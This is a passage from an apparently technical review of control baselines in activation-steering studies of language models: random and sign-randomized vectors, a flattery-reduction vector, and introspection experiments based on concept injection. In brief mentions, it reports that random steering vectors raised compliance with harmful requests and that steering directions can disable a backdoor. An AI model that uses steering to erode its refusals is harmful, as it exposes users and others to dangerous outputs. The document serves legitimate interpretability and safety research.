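The same experiment can lead to opposite conclusions at different steering strengths. In *Genesis Steering*, the constructed vectors and the random direction tied at the lowest strength and differed by at least 86 points at the highest. In the OLMo experiment, the probe vector did not differ reliably from the random vector at strengths 1 and 2.

Too large a steering coefficient also obscures the effect. Averaged over Maczan's three models, a coefficient of 1 gave disclaimer rates of 55% with the disclaimer vector added and 50% with it subtracted. At a coefficient of 2, the rates were 77% and 40%. At 6, all the outputs were broken and both rates were zero.

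In a pilot for the OLMo experiment, run on Gemma-4-31B, the probe vector disrupted the model far more than a random vector of equal norm. At strength 8, the annotating model flagged 22 of 30 stories as degenerate with the probe vector added and 29 of 30 with it subtracted. At strengths 16 and 32, every story steered with the probe vector was degenerate. The random vector produced no degenerate stories at any strength. A comparison based only on the share of social events would have shown a sharp difference between the vectors, because only the probe vector made the stories degenerate.

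Increasing a vector's strength may even change what it does. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four norms. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward a task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated one. He constructed these cases deliberately, and ordinary concept vectors may behave more simply. Still, these cases undermine the assumption that a longer vector in the same direction produces more of the same effect. A random direction that does nothing at one norm could have a distinct effect at another, which also complicates KL matching.

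### Baseline rate

Steering can only increase the rate of a behavior that never occurs without it. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random vectors alone raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. A rate near 50% can move either way, and the same change in log-odds moves it by many more percentage points than a rate near 0%. For example, lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a rate of 40% to about 20%, and a rate of 1% to about 0.4%.

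This may be part of why the random vectors in Qwen and OLMo had visible effects, since both behaviors started at about 40%. It cannot be the whole reason, because Llama's disclaimer rate started at 52%, with even more room to change, and its random vector had little effect.

Whether the experimenter wants more or less of a behavior may matter more than its starting rate. The random vectors reduced the behavior in both Qwen and OLMo. Complying with a harmful request likewise involves the loss of a refusal. By contrast, random vectors did not make Gemma write better analogies. A disturbance can prevent a disclaimer in many ways, but it is much less likely to produce a good analogy. If this holds generally, a random control is a harder test for vectors meant to suppress a behavior than for vectors meant to produce one. Switching off a backdoor is also suppression, so random directions may have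 been unusually effective there.

The evidence for this pattern is limited because the Qwen and OLMo results each come from one random vector. A disturbance also sometimes adds something to the output, as when random vectors made Gemma-3's text melancholic.

### Outcome measure

More random vectors count as successes when the definition of success is broader. Of the 150 random vectors in the persona study, 57% had some consistent effect, about 14% had a recognizable one, and none induced the Assistant persona. A researcher who steers first and then looks for a pattern should therefore compare the result with the rate at which random vectors produce any nameable pattern. A researcher who predicted melancholy before steering should compare it with the much lower rate at which random vectors produce melancholy.

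How the experimenter scores broken output also affects the results. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* gave stories without events a score of zero. In the Gemma-4 pilot, broken output therefore counted as a drop in social events, and both the probe vector and its negation seemed to suppress them. In the main OLMo experiment, the rule lowered the average for the probe vector added at strength 32, because 7 of 100 stories had no events. The social share rose from 67% to 72% when counting only the 92 sets of matched stories in which every condition had events. This is an imperfect correction, because steering influenced which stories remained.

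Xu's harmonic mean prevents incoherent text from scoring well just because it contains many analogies, but it can hide opposing changes. A random vector that slightly improved analogies and slightly reduced fluency might leave the combined score unchanged. Reporting the component scores for both the random vectors and the analogy vector would show whether this happened.

### Vector quality

The backdoor experiment is the most direct evidence that the choice of vector matters. Harabor and colleagues compared a probe direction and a trigger-based direction on the same problem, and only the trigger-based one outperformed random directions. So when a concept vector does no better than random vectors, the researcher may have found the wrong direction, and steering may still be able to affect the behavior.

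A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its vector steers. The story-planning study measured accuracy by average precision, which is higher when a probe ranks the correct cases first. For social events, the probes scored 0.679 in OLMo and 0.673 in Gemma-4. The probe vector steered OLMo in both directions but broke Gemma-4's stories without controlling their content.

Some vectors fail because the model rarely shows the behavior the researcher needs to record. Maczan also built vectors for statements such as "I feel". Adding them made such statements more frequent in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, which made the statements too rarely for him to estimate a clean direction. A random vector might have as much effect as a poorly estimated one, even if the model contains a usable direction for the behavior.

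A weak result can also be due to the model's limited abilities rather than the vector. Xu extracted analogy vectors from versions of Gemma-2 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The best combined scores for these models were between 1.36 and 1.88, compared with 3.52 to 3.90 for the trained versions on the same questions. Xu interprets this to mean that the analogy direction exists in these models but does not influence their behavior. However, the models scored only about 1.2 out of 5 for addressing the question under any condition. If the analogy vectors did no better than random vectors in these models, it would be unclear whether the direction was inert or the models could not produce an explanation in which an analogy might appear.

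## Comparison vectors that share the concept vector's construction

A concept vector may outperform isotropic random vectors simply because it comes from real activations. Vectors built from the same prompts, or by the same method for another task, share this advantage, so they are harder to beat. But some of them are close copies of the concept vector, so a tie can be hard to interpret.

### A flattery vector against 960 control vectors

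Luo and colleagues compared a CAA vector meant to reduce flattery in Qwen3-14B with 320 vectors from each of three control families, all scaled to nearly the same off-target KL. They added each vector at layer 28 and measured the change in the logit difference between two possible answers, averaged over 128 test items. A positive change favored the answer without flattery. They set the significance threshold at 0.01 before running the test.

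The concept vector raised the score by 4.23. The table shows how the control vectors compared, and how closely they resembled the concept vector.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that matched or beat the concept vector | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
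| Principal-component | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The concept vector therefore passed against the first two families and narrowly failed against the third, where it would have passed if two fewer vectors had outperformed it. The four sign-randomized vectors that did better had cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80 with the concept vector. No control vector that differed greatly from the concept vector outperformed it.

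### Why sign-randomized vectors resemble the concept vector

Random sign flips shrink the component that the activation differences share but don't cancel it. The rest of the resulting vector is about as small, and rescaling the vector then enlarges both.

Suppose each of 100 differences has a shared part of length 3 and a private part of length 4, and the private parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. Averaging without flips keeps the shared part at 3 and reduces the private parts to $4/\sqrt{100}=0.4$, so the concept vector points almost exactly along the shared part. Randomly flipping the differences' signs before averaging multiplies the shared part by the average sign, which typically has a size of $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, so the shared part shrinks to about 0.3. The private parts still average to a length of 0.4. The resulting vector typically has a cosine of about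 $0.3/0.5=0.6$ with the concept vector or its negation. With 10,000 differences, the two lengths would be about 0.03 and 0.04, which gives the same typical cosine.

The general derivation follows the same steps. Let $u$ be the concept vector scaled to length 1, $d_i$ the difference for pair $i$, and $p_i=d_i^\top u$ the part of that difference along the concept vector. The signs $\epsilon_i$ are independent and average zero, so the cross terms vanish:

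$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i p_i\Big)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i d_i\Big\|^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\|d_i\|^2$$

The cosine is the component along $u$ divided by the vector's length. If that length varies little from draw to draw, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i\|d_i\|^2}}$$

The number of pairs cancels, so a larger dataset alone does not make the control vectors less similar to the concept vector. The square of $A$ is the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along the concept vector. The control vectors differ less from the concept vector when the dataset expresses its contrast more consistently. If all pairs had the same difference, $A$ would be 1, and every sign-randomized vector would be a multiple of the concept vector, possibly a negative one.

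For the flattery vector, $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.58. Luo and colleagues also simulated 4,000 sign-randomized vectors for each of 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and $A$ predicted it with an average error of 0.075. In the most extreme case, 48% of the control vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5. By symmetry, about as many must have been below −0.5, so only about 4% differed much from both the concept vector and its negation. All 21 cases used Qwen models, so other model families may behave differently.

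The p-value is still correct when control vectors retain alignment with the concept vector, as long as the swaps are valid under the null hypothesis. But the test has little power to distinguish the concept vector from control vectors that are nearly identical to it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting $A$ and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value. Computing them requires only the stored activations.

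Balancing the flips may reduce the problem. If exactly half the signs are negative, the average sign is zero, so the shared part in the example cancels completely. Some alignment can remain when the pairs express the contrast with different strengths, because the flipped and unflipped pairs then don't cancel exactly.

### How effect grows with alignment

The 960 control vectors varied widely in cosine similarity to the concept vector, so Luo and colleagues could compare each vector's effect with its similarity. The table groups the control vectors by cosine similarity, and the last row shows the concept vector.

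| Average cosine | Vectors | Average effect | Share of the concept vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

A cosine of 0.30 with the concept vector was enough for 73% of the full effect. Outperforming isotropic vectors is therefore an easy test, because their cosines were all close to zero. Vectors that shared only a modest part of the concept vector's direction would typically have passed it too.

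A weakness of this comparison is that the cosines were not assigned. Isotropic vectors almost never reach 0.30, so the vectors in that row came from the other two families. Those vectors also had other things in common with the concept vector, including the subspace where activations vary most, so an arbitrary vector with a cosine of 0.30 might have had a smaller effect.

KL matching may also contribute to the early rise. Suppose only the part of a vector along the concept direction affects the behavior, and let $F_u$ and $F_w$ be the sensitivity of the model's predictions along the concept direction and along the rest of the vector. If the two parts contribute separately to the KL, a KL-matched vector with cosine $c$ has this share of the concept vector's effect:

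$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+(1-c^2)\,F_w/F_u}}$$

If all directions are equally sensitive, a comparison vector with a cosine of 0.30 to the concept vector gives 30% of the concept vector's effect. If the concept direction is ten times as sensitive as the rest, the same cosine gives 71%, because the experimenter has to lengthen the comparison vector to reach the target KL, which also lengthens its component along the concept direction.

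The part of a concept vector that produces its effect may also be small. In their study of answer letters, Gao and colleagues isolated the component of their CAA vectors that lay in the few directions to which the letters' logits were most sensitive. This component contained 15.4% of the squared length (a cosine of 0.39 with the full vector) but kept 96.3% of the vector's effect on the letters. Two vectors can therefore share nearly all of the component that affects an outcome and still have a low cosine.

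In a more controlled test, Luo and colleagues also built vectors with a set cosine to the gradient, the direction in which the behavior score rises fastest, and chose the remaining component at random. At equal KL, the effect was 1.70 for a cosine of 0.02, 2.50 for 0.05, 3.42 for 0.10 and 4.27 for 0.20. The flattery vector's cosine with the gradient was only 0.15.

These vectors also gave an estimate of how strict the comparison was. In an earlier run with 100 draws per family, only vectors with a cosine of 0.20 with the gradient reliably exceeded the 95th percentile of all three families. Vectors at 0.15, about as well aligned with the gradient as the flattery vector, did not. A vector with a known effect on the behavior can therefore fail this audit. A cosine of 0.07 was enough to exceed every draw from the isotropic family.

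### Subtracting the average random effect

The isotropic vectors' average effect of 1.12 was 26.5% of the concept vector's. This ratio is not enough to conclude that 26.5% of the concept vector's effect is generic and the rest is specific to the concept.

The results with the negated vector contradict this reading. The part of the effect that reversed with the sign was 4.07. If any disturbance of this size also added 1.12, the concept vector would have raised the score by 5.19 and its negation would have lowered it by 2.95. The concept vector actually raised the score by 4.23 and its negation lowered it by 3.90, so the part that didn't depend on the sign was only about 0.17, or 4% of the concept vector's effect.

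The control vectors may explain why the two figures differ. Pairing the groups in the table above that have opposite cosines splits the average effect at each level of alignment into a part that changes sign when the cosine does and a part that does not.

| Size of the cosine | Part that reverses | Part that stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 0.12 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| 0.49 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
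| 0.89 | 3.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 4.07 | 0.17 |

The part that stays the same is large for vectors nearly perpendicular to the concept vector and almost disappears for vectors that closely resemble it. So the 1.12 is the typical effect of perpendicular directions on this score, not a fixed amount that every vector of the same strength contributes.

The second-order expansion of the score implies a similar decline. A vector with cosine $c$ has a fraction $1-c^2$ of its squared length in perpendicular directions, and the curvature along those directions matters less as that fraction shrinks. If curvature were the only cause, the sign-independent part would be about 0.98 at a cosine of 0.49 and 0.39 at 0.89. The prediction at 0.89 is close to the measured value, but the one at 0.49 is too low. This mismatch is unsurprising given the size of the disturbances and the mixture of control families.

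The sign-independent part can also differ between datasets. In a later experiment with factual claims, the concept vector raised Qwen3-14B's score by 0.37 and its negation lowered the score by 0.90, so the sign-independent part was about −0.27.

The average score of random vectors is still a useful benchmark, because if a concept vector had scored 1.2 in the main experiment, there would have been little reason to think its direction mattered.

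### Items on which steering backfired

An average effect can hide items on which steering moves the answer the wrong way, so Luo and colleagues also compared the seventh-lowest of the 128 item effects, roughly the fifth percentile. The flattery vector's value was −1.50, which was not significantly better than any of the three control families (adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97). In one family, about 97% of the control vectors did at least as well.

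The failure is more informative about uneven effects than about specificity. A vector that changed nothing would score zero on this measure and beat the flattery vector. Weak control vectors have a similar advantage because they move no item very far. Luo and colleagues had not measured how often the test would detect a good vector, so they treat the result as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence against it.

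Positive controls, run with 999 draws per family and 512 items, tested whether any vector could pass both the average test and the test on the worst items. One set of vectors pushed the models to continue English text in French, and another was meant to detoxify their output. The French vectors passed every comparison in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The detoxification vectors passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

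These passes do not fully validate the main test. The experiment used balanced sign flips, with eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs, which may have made the sign-randomized vectors less like the concept vectors and therefore easier to outperform. None of the three results still passed in a sensitivity analysis that allowed one sign to be slightly more likely than the other.

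### Correcting users or opposing them

Luo and colleagues next tested whether the effect carried over to FEVER, a collection of claims for fact checking, using 512 claims for construction and 1,024 for testing. The average score moved in the expected directions in Qwen3-14B but not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite or Gemma-3-27B. Accuracy did not improve reliably in any of the three models, and none passed the full comparison with the control families.

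A model that flatters less should correct users who are wrong without contradicting users who are right. To test this, Luo and colleagues took 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. For each fact, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They steered Qwen and DeepSeek with their existing vectors and scored each model separately on complete answer choices and on possible continuations.

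In all four cases, the vector raised the score for correcting users who were wrong. In three, it also lowered the score for agreeing with users who were right, which suggests that it made the model more likely to oppose users in general. Tests using only prompts where the user was wrong would have shown four successes, and testing random vectors on the same prompts would not have revealed the problem.

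The exception was Qwen on answer choices. Its adjusted p-values were 0.009 against isotropic vectors, 0.050 against principal-component vectors and 0.081 against sign-randomized vectors, so the evidence weakened as the controls became more like the concept vector. The higher score also did not improve accuracy when users were wrong, which fell from 79.7% to 78.1%, or one more mistake in 64 questions.

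The results differed again when three human raters judged whether the models' free-form responses stated the correct fact. In DeepSeek, steering raised the rate of correct answers by 17.2 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3.1 points when the user was right. In Qwen, the rate changed by 1.6 points when the user was wrong and did not change when the user was right. Judged by scores, DeepSeek's vector had seemed to push the model to oppose users, but it improved the written answers. Steering had changed Qwen's scores more than DeepSeek's, but it had almost no visible effect on Qwen's written answers. Nearly all responses reached the 64-token limit, so longer answers might have given different results.

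### Shuffled labels in other experiments

Raj's sign-randomized vectors had a mean effect of only 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the CAA vectors. This seems at first to conflict with the results above, because it could suggest that shuffling the labels removed the concept entirely.

But strong effects in opposite directions cancel in that mean, because every sign-randomized vector is as likely to occur as its negation. The CAA vectors exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled vectors in 96% of settings in Llama 2, 79% in Qwen2.5, 70% in Mistral and 53% in Llama 3.1. They exceeded the same percentile of isotropic vectors of equal norm in more than 90% of settings in each model.

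With 20 draws per setting, the comparison depends a good deal on whether any draw is a close copy of the concept vector. In the flattery experiment, 4.7% of sign-randomized vectors had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the concept vector. If the same rate applied to Raj's vectors, about 62% of settings would include at least one copy that close. The rate probably differs between behaviors and models, since $A$ does.

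Raj also scaled the shuffled vectors differently, rescaling them to the CAA vector's norm and using the same coefficient instead of matching their KL. A shuffled vector with a cosine of 0.5 to the CAA vector therefore moved activations exactly half as far in the concept direction as the CAA vector did. With KL matching, it could have moved them more or less than half as far, depending on how sensitive the model was to the rest of the shuffled vector.

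Raj's isotropic vectors also had means near zero, even after KL matching, whereas those in the flattery experiment averaged 1.12. This may be partly because Raj counted movement in the intended direction as positive. If random vectors raised flattery by 5 points regardless of their sign, they would score +5 in the settings meant to increase flattery and −5 in the settings meant to reduce it. The pooled mean could then be zero despite a consistent generic effect.

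*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports another case in which a control constructed the same way as the concept vector was stricter than a random one. In the experiment, models read that an expert favored a particular wrong option on a multiple-choice question, answered the question, and then explained their answer. Eftekharizadeh estimated directions for which option the expert had named, erased them from the activations, and measured how far the model's next-token predictions at the start of the explanation moved toward its predictions when the expert named a different option.

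In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing these directions had more effect than erasing random directions with the covariance of real activations. But directions estimated in the same way from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The scrambled directions removed about as much of the activation as the real ones, so the size of the edit does not explain the result. The whole effect was only about 0.28% of the change from naming a different option. Erasing a direction may also work differently from adding one.

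Another model in that study, Llama-3.2-1B, passed against both controls when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along each direction instead of erasing it. All the directions had length 1, but the activations differed more along the real one, so the typical replacement there was about three times as large as along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as along the random one. The larger edit could account for the success.

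### Vectors for other tasks

A vector for a different task avoids much of the copying problem if the two tasks have little in common. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* describes such a comparison with function vectors, which researchers build by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads while a model performs a task from examples. The experimenters gave the model ten examples with shuffled answers, which obscured the task, and then added the vector at one layer to restore the task.

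The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English words into Spanish. A score of 1 corresponds to the gain from copying in activations from a correctly prompted run at every remaining layer. Within each model, all vectors in the table had the same norm.

| Added vector | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.54 | 0.82 |
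| Difference between correct and shuffled prompts, same question | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average of such differences over other questions | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In Llama, only the function vector for the intended task worked. In Qwen, the vector for a different task did at least as well as the intended one, although their confidence intervals overlap widely. This result is evidence against a task-specific effect, because a vector for a different task should not then have helped the model form the past tense. The two prompt-difference vectors also worked in Qwen, but their success is not evidence against a task-specific effect because they carry information about the intended task.

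Another puzzle is that Llama's averaged prompt difference had almost no effect at a norm where the function vector worked well. The averaged difference is close to a CAA vector for translation, and building it seems as reasonable a way to get a translation vector as building a function vector.

Subtracting the random result for Llama would raise the function vector's score from 0.82 to 1.14, which is more than the reference gain from replacing the activations at every later layer. That random result comes from a single random direction.

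The experiment covers one task and one layer for each model, both chosen because steering worked there, so it does not establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama. The vectors' norms were also 77 times the typical difference between correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. When the experimenters shrank the function vectors to the size of that difference, the scores fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. Qwen's response to the wrong-task vector may occur only with such large additions.

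### Naming a direction

If several vectors have the same effect, a behavioral test cannot single out one of them as the model's representation of a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical version of this argument. For small changes, the shift in the model's logits is $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the logits respond to the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0=0$, then

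$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv$$

so adding any multiple of $v_0$ to the steering vector leaves the output unchanged. The argument requires that such a direction exist, and that it work for all the prompts under study, since $J$ differs from prompt to prompt.

Their experiments support the conclusion only weakly. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness, and found little change in the output. But they did not scale the steering vectors to length 1. If a steering vector has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only 11°, so similar behavior is to be expected.

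They also compared mean-difference vectors with principal components of the activations and found similar effects even when the two pointed in very different directions. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between them was −0.54. Two such different directions may steer equally well, but their effects would also look similar if neither vector changed sentiment much.

The experiment with reassigned answer letters showed that even an unusually effective direction can be mislabeled. Gao and colleagues also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and shuffled the order of the options on the page. Their vectors still favored the label at the same place in alphabetical or numerical order, so a vector built to favor C favored Z or 3. The function vectors had a similar limitation. When the prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, the part of the steering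 effect that followed the correct answer was slightly negative in both models.

Hewitt's experiments raise a more basic difficulty with naming a direction. Naming usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. In a common version, a longer vector means a more intense concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt looked for counterexamples by training steering vectors with gradient descent. The training objective rewarded the desired responses and penalized other changes in the model's predictions.

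In the four-task experiment, he trained one vector $v$ together with four coefficients $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_4$, so that adding $\alpha_i v$ steers the model toward task $i$ and not the other three. One task was writing with negative sentiment. All four added vectors have a cosine of 1 with one another, so a table of effects by cosine, like the one for the flattery vector, would put them in the same row even though they steer toward different tasks. His counterexample to combining concepts by addition is a pair of vectors whose sum steers toward an unrelated task.

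One objection is that gradient descent can find contrived vectors unrelated to how a model normally represents concepts. Hewitt replies that autoencoder features and averaged activations are not obviously more natural, and that trained vectors often steer better with less damage to the output. He invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his examples. The reply is fair, but it does not show that CAA vectors commonly behave like his trained vectors.

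A steering direction that works at one norm may not have the same meaning at others. Testing a flattery vector at a single norm gives evidence about the vector at that norm, in that model and layer. Calling its direction a flattery direction would require testing several norms and scoring both flattery and unrelated behaviors at each one.

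## Controls in steering studies of self-report and evaluation awareness

Some steering experiments ask a model about the steering itself, or use steering to change whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. These experiments need control questions as well as control vectors, because a steered model may give the expected answer to almost any question of the same form.

### Concept injection and the meaning of "yes"

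In a concept-injection experiment, researchers add a concept vector and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. Lindsey (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*:

1. Record the model's activation on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for other words.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
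3. Add the vector from just before the question onward, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.
4. Repeat the question without the vector.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without a vector, none of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials.

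A "yes" has at least three possible explanations. The model may have detected the change in its activations. The vector may make "yes" more likely on any question, much as Gao and colleagues' vectors favored an answer letter. Or the vector may make the model less certain of every answer, including the "no" it would normally give. The second and third explanations remain possible even if the model names the right concept, because a bread vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread, and a model that says "yes" for either of these reasons may well name bread when it must then name a thought.

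Random vectors and unrelated questions test different explanations for a self-report. Suppose, in a made-up experiment, that a concept vector raises the rate of "yes" on the injection question from 0% to 30%, while random vectors of the same norm raise it to 2%. This shows that the vector's direction matters. But if the concept vector also produces 30% "yes" when the model is asked whether penguins live at the North Pole, the direction matters because it makes the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. If the penguin question stays at 0%, a general bias toward "yes" is less likely, but without the random vectors the researcher would not know whether any disturbance makes the model report injected thoughts.

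### Random vectors on the injection question

Lindsey tried random vectors on Claude Opus 4.1. The model reported no injections until the random vectors had the norm of a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported one in only 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4. Their 20% success rate counts only trials in which the model also named the concept correctly. A random vector has no concept to name, so the gap in detection alone may be wider than the gap between 20% and 9%. Size still had some effect, since the model never reported an injection when there was no vector. The words it named under random vectors, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no visible pattern.

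Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Latent Introspection*, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They had fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so the model could not infer the injection from its own strange output. They then removed the vector before asking about an injection and measuring the probability of "yes".

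For each of nine concepts and ten repetitions, they also drew random noise with the same norm as the concept vector. Averaged over 16 versions of the prompt, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points and concept vectors raised it by 21.1. In one version, which contained a vague question and a poetic text about attention, noise raised the probability by 10.9 points and concept vectors raised it by 45.1. Across the other 15 versions, noise must therefore have lowered the probability by about 0.5 points on average. A researcher who had used only that one version would have reported a substantial generic effect.

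A task without "yes" or "no" answers avoids a tilt toward either one. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed models ten labeled words and added a vector at one of them or at none. The models had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The table shows the results in percent when the labels were digits in their usual order. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

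| Model | Concept vector located | Random vector located | Any position named, random vector | Any position named, no vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 6.7 | 24.9 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.7 |

The models named a position no more often with random vectors than with no vector. The control used 600 random directions per model, at relative strengths between 3 and 6. By the normalization formula, adding a perpendicular vector at these strengths leaves about 16% to 32% of the original signal at the affected word. The models thus failed to report changes that replaced most of the signal there.

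The comparison favors the concept vectors, though. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which concept vectors worked best, then kept the 300 words that the models located most accurately. They did not screen the random directions. Screening cannot explain why the random vectors had no effect at all, but it makes the gap larger than it would be for a typical word.

Other work may suggest otherwise. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites Fornasiere and colleagues' *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*. But dropout sets random coordinates to zero, and noise can change from token to token, so neither necessarily resembles one random vector added at every position.

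### Control questions

Lindsey also injected concept vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise. The answers became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2, which most of the main tests used.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found the opposite in a small model. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength and measured how much the logit of "yes" rose relative to "no". They compared the shift on a question about an injected thought with the shift on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006 logits. A general tilt toward "yes" therefore explained the whole effect in this model.

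The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because one comes from written answers and the other from logits. When the answer to a question is obviously "no", the probability of "yes" is near zero, so its log-odds can rise a lot while the model keeps answering "no".

*Latent Introspection* used four kinds of control question. When the injection question described the intervention correctly, responses to control questions with clear answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Responses shifted by up to 8.0 points on questions of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, responses to this last kind shifted more than responses to the injection question.

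The injection question had its largest shift, from 0.8% to 39.9%, when the prompt included a text explaining how a model might access its earlier states. This change of about 4.4 in log-odds would raise a probability of 0.001% to only 0.08%, so the clear questions could not have revealed a tilt of that size. The confusing questions are a better test because the model is less sure of them. They moved less than the injection question under this prompt, which favors an effect specific to that question, but there were only four of them. Running the noise vectors on those four questions would help show whether the concept vectors created a tilt or whether any disturbance shifts uncertain answers.

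Lederman and Mahowald (2026) give better evidence against a general tilt in larger models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and converted intermediate-layer activations into token probabilities. When a steered model answered "no" to the injection question, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal value. On plain factual questions, steering left the ratio at or below its normal value in most layers. Because this compares ratios, an obvious answer cannot mask the tilt in the same way.

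The steered model did sometimes say yes to questions that resembled the injection question. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half of the trials a researcher would give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. At layer 30 and strength 6, it said yes in 29% of trials. It also said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers when asked, in the same format, whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. On the real injection question, the rate at that layer was 53.9%, averaged over five strengths. If the question about hands measures how readily the steered model accepts any claim of this form, that readiness could explain about half of the reports of injection without any detection.

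Lederman and Mahowald also showed the steered model a transcript and asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into another model. At many layers, it answered yes as often as it did when asked about itself. At early layers, it answered yes much less often about the other model, and they at first took this as evidence that the steered model had direct access to its own states. They later asked about the steered model itself in an equally long prompt and found similarly low rates, so prompt length could account for the gap. A control question can therefore mislead if it differs from the main question in more than its subject.

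### Detecting a change without identifying it

Both models reported an injection much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. Qwen's detection rate peaked at 53.9% and its rate of correct identification at 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering Qwen before it began to answer, detection hardly changed but mentions of the injected concept fell sharply at middle and late layers. They conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that continued steering produces many of the correct names.

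A shuffled-label control guards against crediting a model for concepts it would name regardless of the injection. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses one with models that process both images and text. The model reports what it sees, whether it detects an injection, and which concept was injected. The experimenters then score the named concept against both the correct concept and an unrelated one. A model that says "apple" whatever they inject should do no better with the correct labels than with the shuffled ones. The study also includes a random direction at the same relative strength.

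Qwen2.5-Coder-32B retained some information about an injected concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, in a new order on each trial, and asked which one they had injected. At an intermediate layer, the probabilities of the numbers carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. Because the answer was a number, a tendency to say words related to the concept could not have produced this result. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the concept's effects may persist in the activations without the model recognizing them as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

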